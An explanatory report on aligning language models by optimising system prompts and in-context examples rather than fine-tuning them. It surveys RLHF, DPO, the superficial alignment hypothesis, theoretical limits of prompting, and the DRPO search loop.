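# Aligning language models by optimising their prompts instead of fine-tuning them

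## What does it mean to align a model by its prompt?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it on an enormous quantity of writing, much of it from the internet, adjusting its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) until it predicts the next word well. A model with only this pre-training is called a base model. People who build chat assistants commonly use "aligning" to mean turning a base model into a system that answers people helpfully, truthfully and without doing harm. The standard way to do this is more training. The alternative is to leave the weights unchanged and revise the prompt, the text that the model receives before each question. In recent versions of this approach, a language model also does the revising.

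### From continuing text to answering questions

A base model often fails to answer a question even when its weights encode the answer. Fortune (2022) gave the example of asking GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, to which it might well respond with more requests of the same sort. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes several real cases. When asked in French for a story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story assignments. When asked what a list in a piece of code was for, it produced four multiple-choice options and no answer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues chose these prompts to illustrate the problem, and GPT-3 did answer the code question about half the time.

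Making a base model larger is not enough to fix this. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the much larger Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplies George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, a deadline in an internet gambling law and a treaty on plant varieties. A fine-tuned model of the same size names Bush, adds his dates in office and stops. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) lists the usual patterns: the base model repeats the question, invents extra ones, adds background, or answers in a way that people find incoherent or unhelpful. All of these are reasonable continuations of some web page, and training rewarded the model for continuing web pages.

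Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) still trains the model to predict the next word, but on sample queries paired with good answers. For InstructGPT, the assistant that OpenAI built from GPT-3, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write such answers, producing a dataset that covered about 13,000 prompts. This takes a lot of labour because someone has to write every answer in full. Some later developers had an existing assistant write the answers instead, but this still relies on the human work that went into the older assistant.

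Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) asks people to judge answers, which is often easier than writing them. The unit of data is the preference label, a judgement that one answer to a query is better than another. InstructGPT's contractors ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt at a time, and each ranking yields between 6 and 36 such pairs; they did this for 33,000 prompts. A second model, the reward model, then learns to give each answer a score $r$ such that the difference between two scores predicts the human choice:

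$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the query, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. In the last step, the language model answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers without human review, and training shifts the language model's weights towards higher scores, with a penalty for drifting far from the SFT model. In 85% of comparisons, contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to those of the same-sized GPT-3. These labels are noisy, though, because two contractors agreed on a pair only about 73% of the time and most pairs had a single judge.

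Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the model RLHF is aiming for already implies a reward. Up to a term that cancels when one compares two answers to the same query, that reward is $s(y) = \beta\,[\log \pi(y) - \log \pi_0(y)]$, where $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the model gives to the answer $y$, $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability before this training, and $\beta$ sets how closely the model must stay to its starting point. Putting this into the formula above gives a loss that one can minimise directly on pairs of a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$:

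$$-\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)$$

DPO training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, giving the most weight to pairs the model still ranks wrongly. It is simpler than RLHF and takes less computing, but it needs the same preference labels. Leading developers now add a stage that trains the model on problems whose answers a program can check, but Lambert still counts SFT and preference training among the core stages.

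### The prompt as the thing to optimise

Ouyang and colleagues also tried improving GPT-3 by prompting alone. Two of them each spent an hour looking for the best text to place before a user's instruction, and they kept the text that scored highest under the reward model. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 with this text 71% of the time, compared with 85% against GPT-3 without it. So this brief search recovered part of what the training had achieved. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described the training as unlocking capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out through prompt engineering alone. That leaves open how much a better prompt could bring out, and whether a machine could find one.

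Such a prompt usually has two parts. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that precede every user query; "You are a helpful assistant" is the minimal version, and longer ones set the tone and impose limits. An in-context example is a sample query with a model answer, which the language model tends to imitate. The two together make up the alignment prompt. Singla, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Rewarding with Prompt Optimization Enables Tuning-free Self-Alignment of Language Models*, write the arrangement as

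$$y = \mathcal{B}(x \mid \mathcal{P}, \mathcal{I}_K)$$

where $\mathcal{B}$ is the unchanged model, $\mathcal{P}$ the system prompt and $\mathcal{I}_K$ a set of $K$ in-context examples. Prompt optimisation is then an automatic search for the $\mathcal{P}$ and $\mathcal{I}_K$ whose answers score best, on average, over the kinds of query that users send. The method of Singla and colleagues, DRPO for short, is the main example in what follows.

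### What "inference-time" can mean

Inference is running a finished model to produce answers, and researchers use "inference-time" for almost anything that improves the answers without training. The label covers procedures that need quite different amounts of computation. Singla and colleagues call DRPO inference-time optimisation, although it searches for a prompt only once for each model, before anyone uses it, and the developer then reuses the result for every query.

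Other methods adapt the prompt to each query. Lin and colleagues built a simple one for comparison, which searches 800,000 stored pairs of instructions and answers for those closest to the user's query and inserts them as in-context examples. It selects text without rewriting it, but it still requires extra computation for each query, because a server can process a fixed prompt once and reuse the result but must process a new prompt each time.

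Other methods leave the prompt alone and intervene while the model is producing its answer. In *RAIN* (2023), a model with frozen weights searches through possible continuations and rewinds when one turns out badly. *Alignment, Simplified* (Adila, Shin and colleagues, 2024) describes AlignEZ, which has the model write contrasting helpful and harmful answers, uses them to find directions in its internal activations, and shifts the activations along those directions during later answers. From here on, this report focuses mainly on searches that run once and produce a reusable prompt.

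### Self-alignment without labels, then without training

The idea that models could supply their own feedback came from work on training. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) started with an assistant that RLHF had made helpful but not harmless. They prompted it to give harmful answers, had it criticise and rewrite each one using a written principle, and fine-tuned a pre-trained model on the rewrites. That model then produced pairs of answers, a language model chose the better of each pair according to the principles, and these choices replaced human harmlessness labels in the reinforcement learning. About ten principles replaced what would usually be tens of thousands of labels, though the training still used human labels for helpfulness.

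A language model that scores or compares answers in this way is an LLM judge. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) tested whether such a judge can replace human labellers. They showed Google's PaLM 2 a query with two answers, asked which was better, and read off the probabilities of "1" and "2". Because the judge's choice could depend on which answer came first, they asked again with the order reversed and averaged the results. On summarisation, human evaluators preferred the model trained on AI labels to the SFT baseline 71% of the time, and the model trained on human labels 73% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. They rated 88% of answers harmless after training on AI labels and 76% after training on human labels. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labelling cost less than a tenth as much as human labelling.

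Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, came closest to aligning by prompt. They gave the base model LLaMA-65b sixteen written principles and five worked examples, and had it answer queries it had generated itself. The procedure took fewer than 300 lines of human writing, compared with some 77,000 annotations, by their count, for InstructGPT. They then fine-tuned the model on its own answers with the principles and examples removed, partly because the prompt added more than 1,700 tokens (words or pieces of words) to every query. The fine-tuned model also did better on their tests than the same model with the prompt, which counts against prompting, although nobody had optimised that prompt.

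All this work drastically reduced the number of human labels but still trained the weights. Lin and colleagues avoided training with URIAL, a method that places a system prompt and three fixed examples before each query to a base model. They took its good results as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that a model learns nearly everything in pre-training and that alignment mainly selects a style of answer. But people wrote URIAL's prompt by hand and did not adapt it to each model's weaknesses.

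The tools for replacing the handwork came from a separate line of research. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) introduced APE, in which one language model proposes instructions for a task and the system keeps those that perform best. The chosen instructions matched or beat human-written ones on all 24 tasks in one collection and 17 of 21 in another. Later systems repeat a cycle of proposing, scoring and revising prompts, and differ mostly in how they search. ProTeGi, by Pryzant and colleagues (2023), uses beam search, which keeps a few of the best candidates for the next round. Singla and colleagues class OPRO, by Yang and colleagues (2023), with the evolutionary methods, which create new prompts from earlier successful ones. PromptAgent, by Wang and colleagues (2023), has a model criticise its own errors and explores the resulting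 revisions as branches of a tree. Work continues with systems such as *APEX* (2026).

Many of the tasks in this line of research have right answers, so a prompt can be scored by counting how many the model gets right. Open conversation, such as advice to a worried tenant, has no answer key, so searching for an alignment prompt requires another measure of quality. The LLM judges from the self-alignment work could provide one. DRPO combines prompt search with an LLM judge. One model rewrites the prompt, and the judge scores the results by criteria it selects for each query.

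### What the experiments count as aligned

Any such search improves whatever its judge rewards, so the judge's criteria matter. The usual test is just-eval-instruct, a set of 1,000 queries that Lin and colleagues assembled from existing collections. Singla and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo rate the answers to 800 of them from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and the answers to the other 200 for safety. In most of this literature, "better aligned" therefore means that a strong language model gave higher marks to individual chat answers.

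Aligning a model by its prompt is useful, but it achieves much less than "alignment" means elsewhere. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2024) adopts a broader definition, in which the problem is to create an agent that behaves as a human wants. Such an agent must behave well reliably, including in situations that no test set anticipated and when people who mean harm instruct it. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned GPT-3 to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and that their models were "neither fully aligned nor fully safe". When told to be as biased as possible, their model InstructGPT produced more toxic text than GPT-3 did, because it was better at following instructions. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories,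 including that a sock helps the brain out of its meditative state. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the training prompts had contained too few false premises for the model to handle this one.

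## Why could a prompt do the work of fine-tuning?

A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so apart from any facts it supplies, it can only bring out what the model has already learned in training. Whether it can replace fine-tuning therefore depends on what fine-tuning adds. If fine-tuning mainly gets a model to answer like an assistant, using knowledge it already has, then suitable text before the query might have the same effect, but a prompt will not be enough if fine-tuning builds abilities that the base model lacks. Researchers have found evidence that fine-tuning does both, and the balance differs considerably between tasks.

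### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, called the first possibility the superficial alignment hypothesis. In their version, a model gains nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, and alignment teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. The internet contains angry forum threads, exam papers and patient explanations, and a base model can continue any of them. On this view, alignment teaches the model to keep to the patient explanations. Zhou and colleagues inferred that a rather small set of examples should be enough to align a model, which is easier to test than the hypothesis itself.

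The researchers fine-tuned the base model LLaMA 65B on 1,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. Three quarters of the examples came from community websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest in a uniform, helpful tone. Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 test prompts. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. In separate tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, more varied questions and better answers improved the results, but adding more examples of the same kind did not.

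This is good evidence that a model can learn an assistant's manner quickly, but weaker evidence about everything else, because the main test was which chat answers people preferred. *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, an early forum post, objected that the paper contained no benchmark tests and that the corollary was false. LIMA was also weak on safety. Only 13 of its training examples showed the model declining a request, and it responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts and to 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. LIMA was still fine-tuned, on 1,000 examples totalling about 750,000 tokens. An alignment prompt usually contains far less text, so LIMA's success leaves open whether three examples and some instructions could do the same.

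### Where an aligned model departs from its base model

Lin and colleagues looked for more direct evidence by comparing an aligned model with its base model token by token. They gave the aligned model a query $q$ and had it write an answer $o_1, o_2, \dots$, always taking its most probable next token. At each position $t$, they gave the base model the same text, $q$ followed by $o_1, \dots, o_{t-1}$, and checked how highly it ranked $o_t$ as the next token. They called a position unshifted if $o_t$ ranked first, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower.

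With Llama-2-7B and its chat version, 77.7% of tokens across 1,000 queries were unshifted, and 92.2% were in the base model's top three. Two other pairs of models, whose aligned versions were trained with SFT alone, also had only a small percentage of shifted tokens. The shifted tokens were mostly words that set the tone or structure of an answer, such as "Thank", "However" and "Here", or cautious words such as "cannot" and "sorry". In an answer about a dog breed, the name "Chihuahua" and the facts about its size appeared at unshifted positions. The base and aligned models disagreed most at the beginning of an answer. After about the fifth token, the aligned model's choice was on average within the base model's top five.

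The base model could write a fluent answer once it had the opening "Thank you for asking! The", which is the most encouraging detail for prompting. An alignment prompt is meant to make such an opening likely without anyone typing it.

Still, the percentages make the two models look more alike than they are. The comparison gives the base model the aligned model's text so far at every position, so the base model's own errors never carry forward. If disagreements fell at random, a base model that agreed on 77.7% of tokens would have less than a 1% chance of matching the aligned answer for 20 tokens in a row ($0.777^{20} \approx 0.006$). In practice, the disagreements cluster near the start, where a different token can change the rest of the answer.

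Tokens also differ enormously in importance. If someone asks for help with a burglary, a reply that opens with "I cannot" will usually go on to refuse, and one that opens with "Here" will usually go on to help. Both "cannot" and "Here" are among the tokens that Lin and colleagues found often shifted. A count of tokens gives the choice between them the same weight as the choice of a comma, though it may decide whether the model is safe. (The same concentration in the opening words makes safety training easier to circumvent, as a later section explains.)

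The result also may not carry over to newer models that are trained to reason at length before answering. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much of the change from base model to chat model is stylistic, but finds that reasoning ability may be less superficial.

### Retraining only the last layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, measured what a change of style can achieve by itself. A language model processes text through many layers, which produce a list of numbers $h_t$ summarising the text so far. A final linear layer, a matrix $W$, converts this into a score for each possible next token, $W h_t$. Chen and colleagues kept all the earlier layers of the base model and trained only a correction $\Delta W$ to the last one, so that the scores became

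$$(W + \Delta W)\,h_t$$

Chen and colleagues chose the $\Delta W$ that brought the modified model's probabilities as close as possible to the chat model's on the same text. The modified model can prefer different words, but it interprets the question and combines the information exactly as the base model does. They called what it gained this way superficial knowledge.

They compared it with three other versions of Llama-2-7B: the base model with URIAL's hand-written prompt, the base model fine-tuned on LIMA's examples, and Meta's own chat model.

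| Version of Llama-2-7B | Maths: share correct | Harmful requests: share of harmful answers | Toxicity score | Share of answers both true and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.037 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| With URIAL's prompt | 0.049 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| Fine-tuned on LIMA's examples | 0.058 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| With last layer retrained | 0.140 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.66 |
| Chat model | 0.230 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.68 |

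The prompt removed almost nine tenths of harmful answers, nearly as many as the chat model did, but it recovered only about 6% of the chat model's gain in maths and about a fifth of its gain in truthfulness. A small amount of fine-tuning can be worse for safety than a good prompt. Fine-tuning on LIMA's examples made the model more harmful, probably because it taught the model to comply with requests and included only 13 examples of declining one.

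The same prompt helped the larger Llama-2-13B much more. It raised the model's maths score from 0.066 to 0.177, closing 43% of the gap to the chat model's 0.324. In truthfulness, it closed more than half of the gap. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the comparison suggests that how much a prompt can achieve depends heavily on the base model, and that results from a weak model may understate what prompting can do.

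One of the maths problems shows the limits of changing a model's style. A customer buys 3 dozen doughnuts at \$68 a dozen, 2 dozen cupcakes at \$80 and 6 dozen cheesecakes at \$55. The base model added the three prices and answered \$203. With its last layer retrained, it opened with "To find the total cost", as the chat model did, and correctly worked out \$204, \$160 and \$330, but then added them up to \$894. The chat model gave the right total, \$694. Writing out the steps corrected the retrained model's method, but it still got one digit of the final sum wrong.

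Chen and colleagues saw the same division across 100 test answers. The base model and the chat model differed most in roughly the first ten tokens, and the retrained layer removed nearly all of those differences. It did less well at later positions. Their test is partly arbitrary, because a change can be simple without being confined to the last layer, and a prompt itself influences every layer. But it does show that, for these models, safe-sounding answers require much less change than correct ones.

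### The case for further training

If alignment only selects a format, performance should level off after a few examples. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) found in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* that it often does not. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples of maths, coding, instruction following, or questions that require several linked facts. Accuracy $P$ kept rising with the number of examples $D$, approximately as a power law, $P \propto D^{1/b}$, where $b$ is a constant fitted to each model and task.

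They then had GPT-4o classify the wrong answers to the maths and linked-fact questions. Training on a hundred examples was enough to remove most formatting errors, as the hypothesis predicts. Reasoning errors kept falling as the models trained on more examples.

Their most awkward finding for the hypothesis is that the LLM judges used to test it can favour the less accurate model. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 maths problems. On GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school maths problems, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the maths copy 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers using the instructions from the LIMA study, it chose the LIMA copy's 84.4% of the time and the maths copy's 0.24% of the time. It was rewarding a chatty style over correct arithmetic. On the linked-fact questions, it mostly chose the more accurate model. But much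 of the evidence that prompts can match fine-tuning comes from LLM judges, and this result shows that they can be badly wrong if they aren't told to check the answer.

Lambert accepts part of the superficial alignment hypothesis. His "elicitation theory" is that the base model sets most of the final model's potential, and later training draws it out. The gains from later training can be large. The Allen Institute for AI raised the average benchmark score of its small model OLMoE from 35 to 48 by changing almost nothing else. But Lambert still calls the hypothesis wrong, because developers can now train a base model on maths problems with reinforcement learning, and it will write out long chains of reasoning and improve on a range of other reasoning tests.

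The scale of this training has also changed. DeepSeek's R1, the model that made the method famous, used about 147,000 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning, around 5% of what it took to pre-train its base model. By 2026, a single experiment on how such training scales could take between 10,000 and 100,000 GPU-hours. Lambert expects the elicitation theory to hold only for lighter kinds of later training, which are also the kinds a prompt is most likely to be able to replace.

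### Counting the information that alignment adds

Part of this disagreement is about words. "Knowledge" and "capabilities" have no agreed meaning here, so the same result can count for or against the hypothesis. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced these terms with a quantity. Let $T$ be a task, $\delta$ a target score and $\theta$ the weights of a model. The complexity of the task given the model is the length of the shortest program that reaches the score when it can use those weights:

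$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\,\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\}$$

Here $P_\theta$ is the program $P$ with access to the model. A program written from scratch to solve grade-school maths problems stated in English would need an enormous amount of code. If a few lines and a pre-trained model suffice, most of the necessary information must already be in the model. The hypothesis then becomes that, for many complex tasks of practical interest, a short program reaches a high score once it has access to a pre-trained model.

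This puts prompting and fine-tuning on the same scale. One kind of program contains a compressed prompt, which it places before each query. Another contains a small dataset and fine-tunes the model on it before answering. A third contains the weights of an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that modifies the model. No procedure can find the shortest program in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built many programs of each kind and recorded the length and score of each. The lengths are upper limits on the complexity, because someone might still find a shorter program. They counted only the length of the finished program, not the work of finding it. This suits prompt optimisation, because the search may take a lot of time and computation but still produce only a page of text.

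Some very short programs worked surprisingly well. The base models tested, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems unaided. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, brought the largest model, Olmo3 32B, to 72.2%. Most of that length was the script, which left room for a prompt or a handful of training examples but not for an adapter, since the script that loads an adapter is 8,376 bits long.

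Prompts did less well in the comparison as a whole. They gave the best results only among the shortest programs, where Vergara-Browne and colleagues describe the gains as modest. Fine-tuning on a small dataset did better among programs of medium length, and adapters scored highest overall.

The instruction-following test matters most here. It used IFEval, a set of requests with rules that software can check, such as writing only in lower case or leaving out commas. The models reached their best scores with programs slightly longer than $10^7$ bits, or about 1.25 megabytes. That is tiny compared with the terabytes of text used in pre-training, but it is as long as a couple of novels and much longer than any normal prompt. At $10^5$ bits, closer to the size of a long prompt, scores were far below the maximum.

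Prompts can do better than these figures, though. Vergara-Browne and colleagues varied the number of examples in some prompts, up to the limit of the processor's memory, and tried one hand-written, URIAL-style prompt with two examples. They did not search for better wording, as prompt optimisation does.

They also repeated the measurements on models that had been through full fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Making the program longer than about $10^4$ bits hardly changed these models' scores. SmolLM3, the smallest model, could reach 49.6% on IFEval as a base model and 70.5% after this training. The training data included material for both GSM8K and IFEval, so some of the effect comes from practice on similar tasks. Even so, the results suggest that training stores in the weights much of the information a developer would otherwise have to supply, and that a short prompt can then make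 use of it.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer the critics by pointing to $\delta$. Raghavendra and colleagues and Lambert had taken the hypothesis to mean that a few examples bring a model to its best performance. Under the new definition, a task can be simple at one score and very complex at a slightly higher one. Olmo3 32B reached 78.4% on GSM8K with a program of about 150 kilobytes, the size of one photograph, and much longer programs scored barely higher. Both sides' results fit that pattern. Retraining the last layer, as Chen and colleagues did, turned out to produce programs that were neither short nor especially accurate, so its failure at maths does not prove that maths needs a lot of new information.

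The reply works, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute. Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't specify how short a program must be to count as "short" or how high a score must be to count as "high", and they acknowledge that they know of no principled way to set these limits. Their main tests also don't measure whether a model is honest or refuses dangerous requests. To avoid confusion with work on AI safety, they describe models as "adapted" to a task rather than "aligned".

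### Eliciting a capability or creating one

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, distinguish elicitation from creation by what the model could already produce. Elicitation makes existing behaviour more reliable, while creation makes new behaviour attainable. Knowing whether the developer used SFT or reinforcement learning is not enough to tell which occurred.

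Their argument starts from the ideal result of RLHF. If $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the original model gives to an answer $y$ to the query $x$, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward, then the model that best balances reward against staying close to the original is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where a larger $\beta$ keeps it closer. Training multiplies the old probabilities by a factor that depends on the reward. Suppose a good answer has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and a common bad one 1 in 2. The good answer becomes the more likely of the two once its reward is higher by more than $\beta \ln 500$, or about $6.2\beta$. A modest change in reward or in $\beta$ can therefore produce what looks like a sudden new ability, though the model could always have given that answer.

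A language model gives almost every string of text some tiny probability, so the claim that it "could always have" produced a behaviour needs a limit. Li and Liu call the behaviour a model can produce within a given budget of sampling and search its accessible support. They distinguish four cases. In the first, the model already does the desired thing fairly reliably, and training stabilises it. In the second, it does so rarely, but often enough to appear in repeated attempts. In the third, the behaviour requires a series of unlikely steps, and in the fourth it is out of reach altogether. They place much of instruction following, formatting and style in the first case.

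One would expect an alignment prompt to succeed there. It might also help in the second case, since a good instruction can make a rare answer common. However, the categories depend on the budget, and Li and Liu offer no single way to measure accessible support, so the categories are more useful for framing a claim than for testing one.

### How close the best prompt could come

All these experiments used particular prompts, and a better one might always exist. Theorists have tried to work out what the best prompt could achieve.

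Trivedi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Align-Pro*, compared an ideal prompter with ideal RLHF. Their prompter is a second language model that rewrites each query $x$ as a new query $x'$, which then goes to a frozen model $\pi_0$. Training adjusts the prompter to earn the highest reward while staying close to its starting version $\rho_0$, with a parameter $\lambda$ that sets how closely. Let $\rho^*$ be the best prompter by this standard, and let $J$ be average reward. The shortfall compared with the RLHF model $\pi^*$ then has an upper limit:

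$$\begin{aligned} J(\pi^*) - J(\rho^*) \le\; & r_{\max}\,\mathbb{E}\big[d_{TV}(\pi^*(\cdot \mid x),\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid x))\big] \\ & + r_{\max}\,\mathbb{E}\big[d_{TV}(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x),\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid x'))\big] \\ & - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(\rho^*(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\rho_0(\cdot \mid x))\big] \end{aligned}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward, and $d_{TV}$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any set of answers. The first term is large when the frozen model is far from the RLHF model, and no prompter can change it. The second is the disturbance that the starting prompter causes merely by rewriting queries. In the third, $D_{KL}$ measures how far training has moved the prompter from its starting version. This term reduces the limit because training could have left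 the prompter unchanged, and would have moved it only for a gain in reward at least as large as this penalty.

The formula implies that the closer a frozen model already is to the desired behaviour, the less a developer risks losing by prompting it. Trivedi and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that a moderate amount of prompt optimisation can be enough to perform similarly to RLHF, but the formula doesn't quite support it. They proved an upper limit on the shortfall but no lower limit, so the true shortfall could be zero or close to the maximum. The third term also approaches zero as $\lambda$ becomes very large or very small, so pushing the prompter harder does not keep improving the guarantee.

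Their setting also differs from DRPO's in that they assume a known reward and train a prompter to rewrite every query, whereas DRPO produces one fixed text. In their experiments, GPT-4 preferred the answers with the prompter in 11 of 12 comparisons and was evenly split in the other. Average reward also moved closer to that of an RLHF-trained version. But the frozen models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, had already been fine-tuned.

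A different line of theory asks which behaviours a prompt can bring about at all. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, treat a pre-trained model as an ideal guesser that has seen many tasks, and uses the text so far to infer which one it now faces. Writing $\tau$ for the task, its prediction is

$$P(\text{next} \mid \text{text}) = \sum_\tau P(\text{next} \mid \text{text}, \tau)\, P(\tau \mid \text{text})$$

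A prompt is extra evidence that changes the last factor. If the target is a single task that pre-training covered, a long enough prompt can make the model assign it nearly all the probability, and the model then performs as well as possible. According to Genewein and colleagues, this may fail when the target is a mixture of tasks or requires behaviour unlike anything in pre-training.

They demonstrated the first with coin flips. They trained small neural networks to predict flips of coins whose probability of heads could be anything from 0 to 1. A prefix could adapt the networks to a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. No prefix could adapt them perfectly to a coin that is equally likely to be a 20% coin or an 80% coin, though retraining the weights could. This is because a prefix with few heads points to the 20% coin, one with many heads points to the 80% coin, and an even mixture points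 to a fair coin rather than either of the two.

The implications are less clear for an assistant that should help with some requests and refuse others. Pre-training text may contain enough examples of careful, principled people for such an assistant to count as one familiar task. One can also tell a language model in words that there are two possibilities, which is impossible with a network whose only inputs are heads and tails. The second limit is more likely to matter in practice. Genewein and colleagues note that Petrov and colleagues (2024) found the same limit in experiments, where optimised prefixes could bring out skills that a pre-trained model already had but could not teach it new ones.

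Some of these prefixes were "soft", meaning that they were strings of numbers fed directly into the network and did not have to correspond to words. Soft prefixes are more powerful than text. In the single-coin test, a soft prefix of length six gave optimal predictions, which no sequence of six actual flips did. But even soft prefixes have limits. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) constructs datasets for a fixed one-layer transformer and proves that fine-tuning can make the model reproduce them but no soft prefix can.

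DRPO and similar methods write prompts in ordinary text. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied such prompts in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* and proved that, for a transformer with fixed weights, prompts of reasonable length cannot produce every possible set of answers to a set of queries. The intuition is that a hundred yes-or-no questions have $2^{100}$ possible sets of answers, but there are only about $2^{66}$ ways to write ten words from a vocabulary of a hundred, so most sets of answers have no ten-word prompt that produces them. This limit matters little for alignment if the desired answers follow a pattern the model has already learned, but it would matter for a long list of arbitrary facts or exceptions.

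A prompt can be too short or too long. Yu and colleagues showed that a prompt much shorter than the answers it must produce will usually not help a model that fails without it, and that one much longer can leave the query with so little influence that the model gives the same answer to different questions. These results apply to transformers in general, across many possible weights, and a trained model may behave better. Other theorists have proved far more favourable results, including that a prompt can make a transformer compute anything a computer can, but only for specially constructed transformers.

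Yu and colleagues show that finding the best prompt is NP-hard, even for a single query and answer. No known method is guaranteed to find it in a reasonable time in every case, so anyone searching in practice has to settle for a good prompt. They also show that for success on a sample of queries to carry over to new ones, the number of sample queries must grow roughly in proportion to the length of the prompt, because a longer prompt can fit more of the sample's peculiarities.

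## How does the search for alignment instructions work?

Since no known method can guarantee the best prompt, DRPO improves one by trial and revision. The model being aligned answers a query using a draft prompt. GPT-4 Turbo, acting as the evaluator, scores the answer and comments on its faults. GPT-4 Turbo then acts as the optimiser and rewrites the draft using those comments, and the cycle repeats with another query.

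### What the search tries to maximise

Singla and colleagues state the goal as choosing the system prompt $\mathcal{P}$ and the examples $\mathcal{I}_K$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_x}\big[\mathcal{B}(x \mid \mathcal{P}, \mathcal{I}_K)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}_x$ is the range of queries that users send. As printed, the formula leaves out the alignment score. The expression in brackets is the model's answer, and one cannot take the average of a set of texts. Singla and colleagues add in words that $\mathbb{E}$ stands for how well the answers perform on some measure.

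Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *PromptAgent*, an earlier prompt search by some of the same researchers, wrote the measure into their formula. Doing the same for DRPO turns the quantity to maximise into

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_x}\Big[\mathcal{R}\big(\mathcal{B}(x \mid \mathcal{P}, \mathcal{I}_K) \,\big|\, \mathbb{R}_x\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{R}_x$ is a set of criteria suited to the query $x$, and $\mathcal{R}$ is the score that the answer earns on them.

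Singla and colleagues improve the examples first, then hold them fixed while searching for the system prompt. This is simpler than searching for both at once, but it can miss a system prompt and examples that work well only together.

### Drafts, comments and rewrites

Like PromptAgent, DRPO treats the search as a Markov decision process, the standard framework in reinforcement learning for a sequence of choices. The state $s_t$ is the current draft. The action $a_t$ is the evaluator's written feedback, and the transition $\mathcal{T}$ is the optimiser's rewrite, which turns one draft into the next. In the search for a system prompt, one cycle with the query $x_t$ and the finished examples $\mathcal{I}_K^*$ runs as follows:

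$$\begin{aligned} y_t &= \mathcal{B}(x_t \mid s_t, \mathcal{I}_K^*) && \text{the model answers} \\ r_t &= \mathcal{R}(y_t \mid \mathbb{R}_{x_t}) && \text{the evaluator scores the answer} \\ a_t &= \mathcal{E}(y_t \mid \mathbb{R}_{x_t}) && \text{the evaluator comments on it} \\ s_{t+1} &= \mathcal{T}(s_t, a_t) && \text{the optimiser rewrites the draft} \end{aligned}$$

A comment counts as an action, like a move in a game, because different comments on the same draft lead to different rewrites.

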